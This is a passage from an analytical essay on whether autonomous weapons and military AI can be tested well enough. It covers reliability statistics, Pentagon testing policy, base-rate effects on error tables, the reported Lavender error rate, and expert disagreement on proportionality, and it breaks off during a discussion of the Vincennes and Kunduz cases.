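Some systems must be so reliable that testing would take too long to prove it. Aviation engineers often aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argues that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate this for software. The formula above requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would still take 342 years.

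Butler and Finelli also considered a popular way around the problem, having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If two versions each fail in 1% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail together in only 0.01%. But earlier experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. When failure rates are very low, measuring this overlap takes as much testing as measuring the whole system. The same argument applies to a drone that attacks only when two networks agree. If each network errs in 1% of cases and the second shares a fifth of the first one's errors, perhaps because both learned from the same images, the joint error rate is 0.2%, 20 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

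Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, specialists in software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that someone who starts with almost no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for a certain time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running as long again without failing. The same holds for drones. If every error rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely beforehand, the chance that *m* more trials all succeed after *n* flawless ones is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). After 299 flawless trials, the chance of another 299 is 300 ÷ 599, or about 50%.

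Other evidence, such as a careful development process or a good record for similar products, can justify more optimism. Littlewood and Strigini examined these kinds of evidence and doubted that they could make up for so large a shortfall in testing. To believe after a few thousand hours of testing that a system fails only once per billion hours, a person would have to have been nearly convinced before the tests began.

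Driverless cars pose the same problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND started from an American road death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. They calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

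Testing is still useful when an army would accept an error rate of 1% in a few well-defined environments, because it can test for that within months. But trials alone can't establish that a disaster is very rare. It would take about 3 million flawless trials to show that the imaginary submarine's chance of wrongly launching a nuclear missile is even as low as one in a million per use.

### Simulation, fault injection and gradual release

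A simulator can run a million attacks overnight, and no one is hurt if a drone attacks a simulated ambulance. Simulation is very good for finding errors, but it is less reliable for showing that they are rare, because the measured error rate applies to simulated conditions, which may differ from real ones.

Suppose a drone makes 500 errors in a million simulated attacks, a rate of 0.05%. If it then completes 300 real trials without an error, those trials rule out only real error rates above about 1%, which is 20 times the simulated rate. Showing that the real rate is no higher than 0.05% would take 5,990 real trials without an error, and the simulator was used to avoid running that many. More simulated attacks would measure the simulated rate more precisely, but they would not show whether the drone errs as rarely in real attacks.

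Farrell and colleagues give an example from space engineering. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps pieces of debris, then checked them in simulation and on a physical test bed. Some requirements that appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into hardware limits. Fighting in a village is much harder to simulate than a robotic arm grasping debris.

The same researchers used fault injection, deliberately causing faults to see how a system copes, and their monitoring software detected them. Testers of a drone could block its satellite signal, smear mud on the lens or feed it a frozen image, and check that it stops attacking each time. This gives them evidence about rare events without waiting for them to happen. If the drone copes with 299 injected faults, testers have learned how it handles faults like those, but they still have to assume that the faults that occur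 in war will be similar.

An army could also release a weapon gradually. It might begin with 50 drones over open sea, where only enemy warships are in range, and move to less empty places if the drones do well. Each attack then adds a trial under real conditions. This approach depends on the model staying the same between stages and on the early stages resembling the later ones. A good record against warships is little evidence of how the drones would respond to tractors on land.

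Gradual release also depends on finding out what the drones hit. Suppose they make 299 attacks, and investigators can identify the target in 200, all of them lawful. The other 99 may include errors, probably a disproportionate number, since crews tend to find it easier to confirm the destruction of a tank than to identify a burnt civilian car behind enemy lines. Gradual release also raises an ethical problem that trials on a range don't. If the true error rate is 5%, about 15 of the 299 attacks will be mistaken, so measuring the rate this way harms people near the first targets.

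### What the Pentagon requires

American policy on these weapons is in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets out guidelines to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it requires new tests, besides the realistic ones already described, if a system's way of operating changes, for example through machine learning. That is the right response to updates, at least as the policy is written.

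The directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that anyone proposing one must go through a very demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. The exemptions include supervised weapons, such as the warship's gun, that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attack.

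The directive doesn't give a maximum error rate or a minimum number of trials. A weapon has to be "sufficiently" robust, and officials decide what that means for each one. Some flexibility makes sense, since a missile used far out at sea needs less evidence than a drone used in towns. But the public can't check how officials use that flexibility. When asked in 2023, the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

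The rules are also being revised. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 requiring an updated directive to account for AI's rapidly growing abilities. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a deadline of 90 days, which ended in early September. The update could loosen or tighten the testing requirements.

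Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he was not very worried about possible changes, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Soldiers don't want drones that miss the enemy or attack their own side. But they have a weaker incentive to look for rare mistaken attacks on civilians, which may never be discovered and take thousands of trials to measure.

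A US Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the review process into law, set testing criteria, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The repository could be the most useful of these for statistics, because near misses are more common than mistaken attacks and so a rising error rate would show up in them sooner. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

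### Fewer testers and faster approvals

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office in the Pentagon, checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions before troops receive them. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems and another on validating the simulations that testers use as evidence. Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days.

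Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that a year later, auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that the test office had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in one year, although some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completing their tests or being cancelled. The office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies, and staff reported gaps in their expertise on electronic warfare, such as jamming.

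GAO (2026) concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Staff also worried that the armed services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some operational tests. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on that route. The auditors did not report any weapon that had reached troops with a defect the office would have caught, but such defects are also less likely to be found when fewer people are looking for them.

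Outsiders can now see less of the testing that remains. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes how the Pentagon's testing office took its annual reports off the public internet, including old ones that had been available for years. An official said adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The danger is real, since an enemy who knows that a drone fails in fog can attack in fog. It could justify removing such details, but hardly removing every report.

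Hegseth defended the general approach when he announced faster purchasing in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument has some merit, because soldiers also die when a useful weapon arrives late.

In a September 2026 memorandum on weapons that stop drones, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Approvers must issue interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Once one service has tested a system, others that face the same threat must use its results to speed up their own approvals. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued the memorandum in November.

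Sharing test results saves money and is sound when the conditions match. But two bases can face the same enemy drone in very different surroundings. If one is in an empty desert and the other is beneath a civilian flight path, trials at the first are little help in predicting mistaken attacks at the second. The memorandum also forbids a repeat safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. That rule works well for a hardware change such as a new mounting bracket, but nobody can tell whether retraining a network has created new risk without testing it.

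### AI agents and readiness levels

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents (programs that use other software to pursue a goal through many steps) search military data and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to examine whether current methods can provide it.

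They identified eight assumptions behind these practices that hold less well for agents. Testers assume, for example, that they can describe the range of possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent it, and that evidence remains valid until somebody changes the system. An agent chooses which sources to consult, so its inputs are hard to sample. It also stores memories, so it may change from week to week without a declared update. Errors can also build up over a chain of steps. If each of 20 steps independently has a 99% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds only 82% of the time.

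Richard and colleagues conclude that the test results may be sound and the safety claims clear, but that the argument connecting them fails. They recommend narrower claims, such as reliability within a tightly bounded mission, with a date or condition on which the evidence expires and a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Officials would then have to keep revisiting the decision to field a system. The study excludes simple recognition networks, so it doesn't show that tests of a frozen model are inadequate. But an expiry date would suit an adaptive drone well, because its model may have changed by the time a commander receives the test report.

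*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) criticises the scale defence officials use to rate new technology, which runs from 1, when someone has observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has worked successfully in operation. An image-recognition system can reach level 7 by working as a prototype in one realistic setting and still fail on images unlike its training data. The paper proposes five further requirements: the system should follow its commanders' intentions, have test results that justify confidence, remain under proper oversight after fielding, have been trained on suitable data, and have users who understand it.

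They accept that building statistical confidence may take thousands of simulated flights or test cases, but leave decision-makers to judge what error rate is acceptable for a mission. Applying their framework would reveal a programme with no evidence. However, two officials could apply it to the same drone with a 5% error rate and reach opposite conclusions about whether that rate is acceptable.

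### Older weapons had few tests too

Supporters of learning-based weapons can reply that hardly any weapon has met the standard set out here. If a missile costs $1 million, 299 test shots cost $299 million, and repeating them in ten environments would cost nearly $3 billion. Armies have always fired a few dozen test shots, fielded the weapon and learned the rest in war, so it seems unfair to demand thousands of trials of a drone.

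The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had barely tested with live warheads. The torpedo ran deeper than its crews set it to run, and its detonators often fired too early or not at all. The Navy did not fix all the faults until almost two years into the war.

Still, limited tests were often enough, because engineers could use physics to fill the gaps between them. If a shell flies 10,000 metres at 10 °C and 10,200 metres at 20 °C, gunners can safely assume that it flies about 10,100 metres at 15 °C. A network trained on images can't be relied on to behave so smoothly. Shaya's radar networks, for example, became much less accurate at angles missing from their training data, and nobody could have calculated the size of the drop from first principles. A flaw in a shared model also affects every drone that uses it and may make them all attack tractors, whereas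 a faulty fuse usually makes only one shell a dud.

The reply therefore holds for the parts of a drone that behave like older weapons, such as its motors, warhead and steering. It also holds fairly well for a model that is no longer being trained and has an easy task in a narrow setting, such as finding large warships in empty water. Few kinds of object can confuse the model there, and a mistake is unlikely to kill a civilian. The reply fails for a drone that has to pick out military trucks on a busy road, especially if its developers retrain its model every week.

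An army under attack may have nothing better to use than a drone that has had little testing. If the alternative is unguided rockets that scatter across a village, a drone with only 50 flawless trials could well be the safer choice, even though those trials can't rule out an error rate of 5%. To make that comparison, the army would need to know roughly how many civilians the rockets kill.

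## What counts as an error of judgement and how to measure it

To find out whether a machine decides as well as soldiers do, an army has to separate bad decisions from bad aim and bad luck, and count the same kinds of error for both. Comparing how many civilians drones and rockets kill mixes these causes together. The totals would include people killed because a rocket crew chose the right target and missed, as well as people killed because a drone selected a school bus and hit it.

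### Wrong facts, wrong evaluation and bad aim

A judgement error is a wrong decision about whether to attack. It can come from getting the facts wrong, as when a soldier or a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank. It can also come from evaluating correct facts wrongly. An officer who knows that a truck is carrying cement to a school misapplies the law if he attacks it because he thinks anything useful to the enemy's population is a military target. If he orders a strike on a tank and a jammed fin sends the missile into the school, the weapon failed in execution, but his decision may have been right.

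Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, split targeting decisions into smaller tasks. Their first example is a civilian truck parked where enemy forces operate. To leave it alone, a soldier or machine has to recognise it as a vehicle rather than a gun emplacement, a truck rather than a tank, civilian rather than military, and loaded with building supplies rather than ammunition. If each step independently goes right 97% of the time, all four go right only 89% of the time. A camera may also be unable to complete the last step, because the load could be under a tarpaulin.

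Their other example is a group of women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker has to see that the women wear no uniforms or fighters' insignia, that they are cutting grass rather than digging fighting positions, and that they are holding sickles rather than rifles. Nearly all of this is recognition, which supports the authors' view that machines may eventually outperform soldiers in some situations. But somebody did part of the evaluation beforehand by deciding that digging a trench counts as taking part in the fighting and cutting grass doesn't. Carrying food to fighters would be harder to classify, even with a very good camera.

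It is also debatable whether a machine can make an evaluation error at all. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* argues that autonomous weapons don't decide anything, because they only carry out targeting rules people give them. If a drone attacks cement trucks because its owners put them on the target list, the owners judged wrongly. That seems right for the list, but it is less convincing for a trained model's boundary between tanks and tractors, which no person chose and nobody can read. The people who launch the drone are responsible for using it, but none of them decided that tractors were targets.

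### Wrong in hindsight or unreasonable at the time

A single outcome is poor evidence of the quality of a decision, but the outcomes of a long series of similar decisions are good evidence. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint fires at a car when he has grounds to be 60% sure that it carries a bomb, and he turns out to be right. Another soldier fires when she has grounds to be 98% sure, and she kills a family. He did better judged by these two results, but if each of them made 100 such decisions, he would make about 40 mistakes and she would make about two.

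Courts usually have to judge a single decision, so they look at what the attacker knew and could have found out. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said the test for a disproportionate attack is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

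The best-known case on hindsight is that of Lothar Rendulic, a general who commanded German forces in northern Norway in late 1944. He expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army, so he forced the people of Finnmark to leave and had his men destroy houses and almost anything else the pursuers could have used. The pursuit he feared never came. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acknowledged in 1948 that, in retrospect, the destruction might well look unnecessary. It still acquitted him on this charge because, as the situation appeared to him at the time, he could honestly have concluded that urgent military necessity required it. (The tribunal convicted him of other crimes and sentenced him to 20 years in prison.)

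Lawyers now generally expect attackers to have reasonable grounds for their honest beliefs about a target, which includes taking feasible steps to check it. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat that person as one. No treaty sets a percentage for how much doubt is too much. Criminal courts generally require intent or something close to it, so a soldier may carelessly breach the duty to verify a target without being convicted of a war crime.

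A neural network has no honest beliefs, so this standard applies to the people who use it. Suppose a commander has good evidence that 2% of a drone's attacks in open country are mistaken, has no better weapon, and sends the drone where there are few civilians. A court might well find that decision reasonable, even though 2% of the attacks would still be mistaken. Sending an untested drone over a market would be unreasonable even if it happened to hit only military targets.

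Errors therefore need to be counted separately from blame. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and hit the wrong target in 30 of them, and investigators find someone at fault in five of those 30 cases. The human error rate is 3%, not 0.5%. If an army counted every wrong target hit by a drone but only the blameworthy errors of its soldiers, it would understate the soldiers' error rate by a factor of six.

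### The error table

Testers can sort a recogniser's decisions into four groups, according to what each person was and whether the recogniser flagged them as a target. Take one that finds 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians, and suppose that every fighter is a lawful target and no civilian is. In a village with 50 fighters and 950 civilians, the average result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
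|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Civilians | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |

Half of the people the recogniser flags are civilians. In a camp with 500 fighters and 500 civilians, the same recogniser flags 475 fighters and 25 civilians, so only one flagged person in twenty is a civilian.

The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of fighters among the people the recogniser looks at. A short formula gives the odds that a flagged person is a fighter:

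odds after flagging = odds before × (share of fighters flagged ÷ share of civilians flagged)

The recogniser flags 95% of fighters and 5% of civilians in both places, so a flag multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The odds rise from 1:19 to 1:1 in the village and from 1:1 to 19:1 in the camp. For a flag in the village to be as reliable as one in the camp, the recogniser would have to flag no more than about 0.26% of civilians while still flagging 95% of fighters.

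This recogniser is 95% accurate in both places, meaning that it classifies 95% of the people correctly. In the village, a broken recogniser that never flags anyone would also be 95% accurate, because 950 of the 1,000 people are civilians.

Base rates also limit what an army can learn on a test range. If half the people in the trials play fighters, the testers may correctly report that 5% of the drone's attacks were mistaken. A commander who then sends the drone to the village should expect about 50% of its attacks to be mistaken, even if it recognises people there as well as it did on the range.

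### Moving the threshold

These invented figures show how raising the threshold in the village trades mistaken attacks for missed targets:

| Threshold | Fighters flagged (of 50) | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged (of 950) | Civilians among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 49 | 1 | 142.5 | 74% |
| 0.75 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 10 | 9.5 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 25 | 25 | about 1 | 4% |

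Every row uses the same model. Overall accuracy is 86%, 95%, 98% and 97%, so someone who chose the threshold by accuracy would pick 0.90 and flag nine or ten civilians. Someone who cared mainly about civilians would pick 0.98, and an army about to be overrun might want 0.75. The choice depends on how bad each kind of error is, and engineers can't work that out from the table.

Comparisons with people have to account for the threshold at which each side decides that someone is a fighter. Suppose soldiers watching the same village find 80% of the fighters and wrongly pick out 2% of the civilians. At a threshold of 0.75, the machine finds more fighters but also flags more civilians, so neither is clearly better. At 0.90, it finds the same 80% and flags only 1% of civilians, so it is better however one weighs missed fighters against misidentified civilians. People shift their thresholds too.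 Soldiers who have just been ambushed may start firing on weaker evidence, and then they will hit more of the enemy and more civilians, even though their ability to tell them apart hasn't changed. Testers who measure each side at only one threshold can easily mistake a difference in caution for a difference in skill.

### The 10% error reported for Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports that the Israeli army used software called Lavender to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon, because officers approved the strikes. The article, published by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people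 the system had selected. The staff reportedly found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, an error rate of 10%, and the army then authorised its sweeping use.

The staff sampled people the system had already selected, so the 10% is the share of flagged people who were flagged in error, not the share of civilians who were wrongly flagged. One officer said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. If 10% of those were errors, the system wrongly flagged 3,700 people. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so the same performance could also be accurately described as wrongly flagging about 0.16% of civilians.

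Sampling adds some uncertainty. If the sample contained 300 people, the true share of errors was probably between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people.

A larger problem is that the threshold changed, and an error rate measured at one threshold may not hold at a lower one. The same officer said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. Suppose the staff had drawn their sample when the system marked 30,000 people, 27,000 of them correctly, and officers then lowered the threshold to add 7,000 more, half of them militants. The share of errors would have risen from 10% to about 18%.

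It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers as well as fighters. +972 Magazine's article describes the sample as a check of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the 10% as people who were not in Hamas's military wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers because the team used "Hamas operative" loosely. If the people checking the sample used the term just as loosely, they could have counted a civil defence worker as correct. If they did this for 30 people in a sample of 300, the share who were not fighters would be 20% instead of 10%.

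The checkers presumably compared the system's output with other intelligence held by the same army, which could contain the same mistakes. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a similar weakness in the training. In a 2023 presentation, an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that Human Rights Watch believes to be Lavender or a closely related system. The tool used "positive unlabelled learning", in which developers labelled some suspected militants and left everyone else unlabelled. The model looks for unlabelled people who resemble the suspects. Because nobody has confirmed which of the unlabelled people are civilians, developers can't tell from the training data alone how often the model flags civilians. Human Rights Watch also objects that scoring people this way creates a presumption that they are military targets, whereas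 the law requires presuming that they are civilians.

Even a correct name could lead to a mistaken attack. An officer told +972 Magazine that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was a man, which would not catch a man wrongly flagged. +972 Magazine also reports that hours could pass between an alert that a man was at home and the bombing of the house, and he might have left by then. As a hypothetical example, if the name is right 90% of the time, the phone 90% and the location 80%, and these are independent, only about 65% of strikes are aimed at a militant who is there.

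Investigators could have measured the result afterwards. But according to the magazine's sources, the army stopped its usual checks after strikes on junior targets to save time, so it often didn't know whom it had killed. The 10% therefore can't be converted into a rate of mistaken attacks.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account and says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack, and says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. In its reply, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military adds that commanders assess civilian harm for each target individually, based on what they know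 before the strike and not on its results. In a separate statement, the IDF says it is completely false that the software selects targets autonomously or that its use breaks the law.

If analysts did check every name properly, the 10% would be an error rate for leads rather than strikes, and it would matter much less. But the military's reply gives no error rate, and its denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, which described machine learning "for finding new terrorists". The evidence against the military is also limited, because the officers made their claims anonymously and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used these tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

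One of the officers defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right, but to test this, someone would have to give the same names to analysts working without the software and score both the analysts' and the software's judgements against better evidence. Neither the officers' accounts nor the military's reply mentions such a test.

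### Proportionality without an agreed answer

The error table also leaves out people who die because they are near a lawful target. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The military says it applies no such categorical rule. If a strike kills one correctly identified fighter and ten members of his family, the table counts the strike as correct. Whether the strike was an error depends on whether the expected civilian harm was excessive compared with the military advantage.

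In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts can reliably judge how much harm to civilians is legitimate. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers surveyed 289 academic experts in the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 ordinary Americans. Each participant read two military scenarios and answered questions about how much such harm would be legitimate.

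With no correct answer available, the researchers used three other tests. Convergence meant that experts gave similar answers. Sensitivity meant that their answers changed when something relevant changed, such as the value of the target. Robustness meant that irrelevant influences, such as a number mentioned beforehand, had little effect. (These examples are illustrations, not the study's own questions.)

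*Unreliable Protection* reports that the experts and officers did well on sensitivity, unlike the ordinary Americans. But the experts disagreed on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. The level of agreement also differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers.

An expert can be sensitive to the right things and still disagree with every colleague. Suppose two officers each work out the most civilian deaths they would accept by multiplying a target's military value by a fixed number. For a target worth 3, an officer who multiplies by 2 accepts six deaths and one who multiplies by 10 accepts 30. If the value doubles, both answers double, so both officers pass the sensitivity test. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said that nobody can say what the multiplier should be and that the experts could not supply it.

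Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Daniel Statman, another of the researchers, described the Israelis as far less tolerant than their "international counterparts", but officers from only two countries took part. The officers were also judging imaginary attacks, and they may choose differently in a war.

Political views may explain some of the disagreement. *Facts, Preferences and Doctrine* tested 331 lawyers and legal academics on targeted killings and found that their judgements responded to relevant facts but also correlated strongly with ideology. In a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, philosophers discussed the officers' and academics' answers and concluded that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

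This evidence undermines any claim that a machine judges proportionality "as well as a human", because different humans would score the machine differently. Some answers can still be wrong by everyone's standards. Suppose 20 officers name limits between 0 and 25 civilian deaths for destroying a certain rocket launcher. A machine that approves an attack expected to kill 40 civilians exceeds every officer's limit. If it approves an attack expected to kill 10, testers can only report how many of the officers would have done the same.

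Testers can also look for inconsistencies, which reveal errors even when the acceptable number of civilian deaths is unknown. A machine has made an error if it accepts more civilian deaths for a less valuable target, with everything else equal, or if its answer changes with the civilians' religion. Such tests are easy to repeat thousands of times on software. But a machine that consistently accepted 1,000 deaths per rocket launcher could pass them all, so people would also need to set a limit.

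Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, would focus more on how armies reach their decisions and how they investigate the harm afterwards. An auditor can check whether an officer estimated the number of people in a house, considered a smaller bomb and recorded the reasons, even if nobody agrees on how many deaths are acceptable. This works less well for a neural network, because there may be no reasons to examine.

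### Matching trusted people

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the In the Moment programme in 2022 to evaluate algorithms in situations where trusted experts disagree. Its test case is medical triage, in which medics with too many casualties have to decide whom to treat first. Ordinary tests of AI need an agreed right answer to score against. Without one, the programme compares how an algorithm decides with how particular people decide.

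Researchers look for attributes, such as willingness to take risks, that explain why experienced people make different choices. They use scenarios to measure these attributes in a person and in an algorithm, and calculate how closely the two match. If a medic scored 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 for willingness to cross open ground under fire to reach a patient, for example, an algorithm that scored 0.6 would match that medic better than one that scored 0.2. The researchers also plan to show people decisions by medics and algorithms without revealing which is which, and ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

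The approach makes disagreement measurable, and an army could use it to check whether a machine follows a commander's priorities. But if the army used it to assess decisions about attacks, the score would depend on whose judgement the army chose to match. An algorithm modelled on the American officers in the proportionality experiment would probably accept more civilian deaths than one modelled on the Israeli officers, yet each could get a perfect score when compared with the officers it was modelled on. Officers can also share a prejudice, which the algorithm would reproduce. People's willingness to delegate to a machine shows that they trust it, but they might trust it for poor reasons.

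### A surrendering soldier and a child with goats

Suppose a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands while a drone is diving at him. He is no longer a lawful target, so testers have to label each person's status at each moment. If the drone's software doesn't detect the raised hands, the error is factual. If it detects them but follows a rule that treats raised hands as a trick, the people who wrote the rule made an evaluation error. If it recognises the surrender but the drone's steering jams, the failure is in execution. If the soldier raised his hands too late for anyone to stop the attack, lawyers would probably treat the drone like a bullet already fired.

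Additional Protocol I protects a person whom attackers recognise, or in the circumstances *should* recognise, as out of the fight. It is unclear how this applies when a soldier on the spot would have seen a white cloth that the drone's camera could not detect. If "should recognise" covered only what the camera could show, an army with worse cameras would be excused for more mistakes. Researchers measuring errors would do better to use separate footage to record what the person did, and let courts decide whether anyone had an excuse.

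The error rate for surrendering soldiers also needs to be measured separately. The model described earlier labelled all of them as ordinary fighters, an error rate of 100%, yet this barely reduced its overall accuracy.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a harder case in his book *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 he was with a sniper team in the mountains of Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six walked around them with some goats. The soldiers later realised she had been carrying a radio and reporting their position, and Taliban fighters soon arrived. Nobody on the team had suggested shooting her. Yet Scharre thinks the law would have allowed it, because scouting for fighters counts as taking part in hostilities and the law sets no minimum age for that. He argues that a robot programmed only to follow the law might have killed her.

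Some lawyers would reply that soldiers may not kill a child if they can safely detain her or move away. But if Scharre is right about the law, an error table based on lawful targets would record the soldiers' restraint as a missed target and the child's death as a correct result. The facts were clear enough once the soldiers understood about the radio, and a better sensor would only have raised the robot's confidence that she was a lawful target. Such a table can count a good decision as a failure because the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them.

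Testers could add a label for people whom soldiers may legally attack but their army wants them to spare. The army would have to say in advance who belongs in that group. A rule against attacking children would cover the girl, if the machine could tell a child from a small adult, but it wouldn't cover a frightened grandfather whom fighters had forced to carry the same radio.

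## How often people make these errors

Armies don't know how often their crews kill the wrong people. Official investigations explain some of these mistakes in great detail, but they can't show how typical the mistakes are. To measure a human baseline, the error rate against which they compare a machine, testers need counts of every kind of error and of correct decisions. War records usually contain a partial count of the civilians attacked and very little about the civilians whom soldiers examined and spared.

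### Three mistaken attacks

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people on board died, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from a joint civilian and military airfield.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. A crewman briefly saw an identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and reported a possible F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still pointed at the airfield after the airliner had left it. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible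 threat and deciding to fire. Near the end of that time, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's computer showed it climbing until the missiles hit.

Navy medical specialists suggested to the investigators that the difference came from "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort new information to fit that expectation. Several men later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile struck. The crew's error was one of fact, since firing at the aircraft would have been lawful if it had been a fighter starting an attack.

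Other people looking at the same aircraft judged it more accurately. One officer on the Vincennes said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged him. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, two men recognised it as a civilian flight and the captain judged it no threat. The investigators thought the captain of the Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied only on his ship's computer. This is limited evidence in favour of machines, because the computer measured height and speed correctly but could not tell an airliner from a fighter.

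The second case is the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. Doctors Without Borders (2016), which ran the hospital, counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. According to CENTCOM (2016), the US military command for the region, the crew of an AC-130 gunship meant to hit a building about 400 metres away that insurgents controlled. Neither the crew nor the troops they were supporting realised during the attack that the crew was firing on a hospital.

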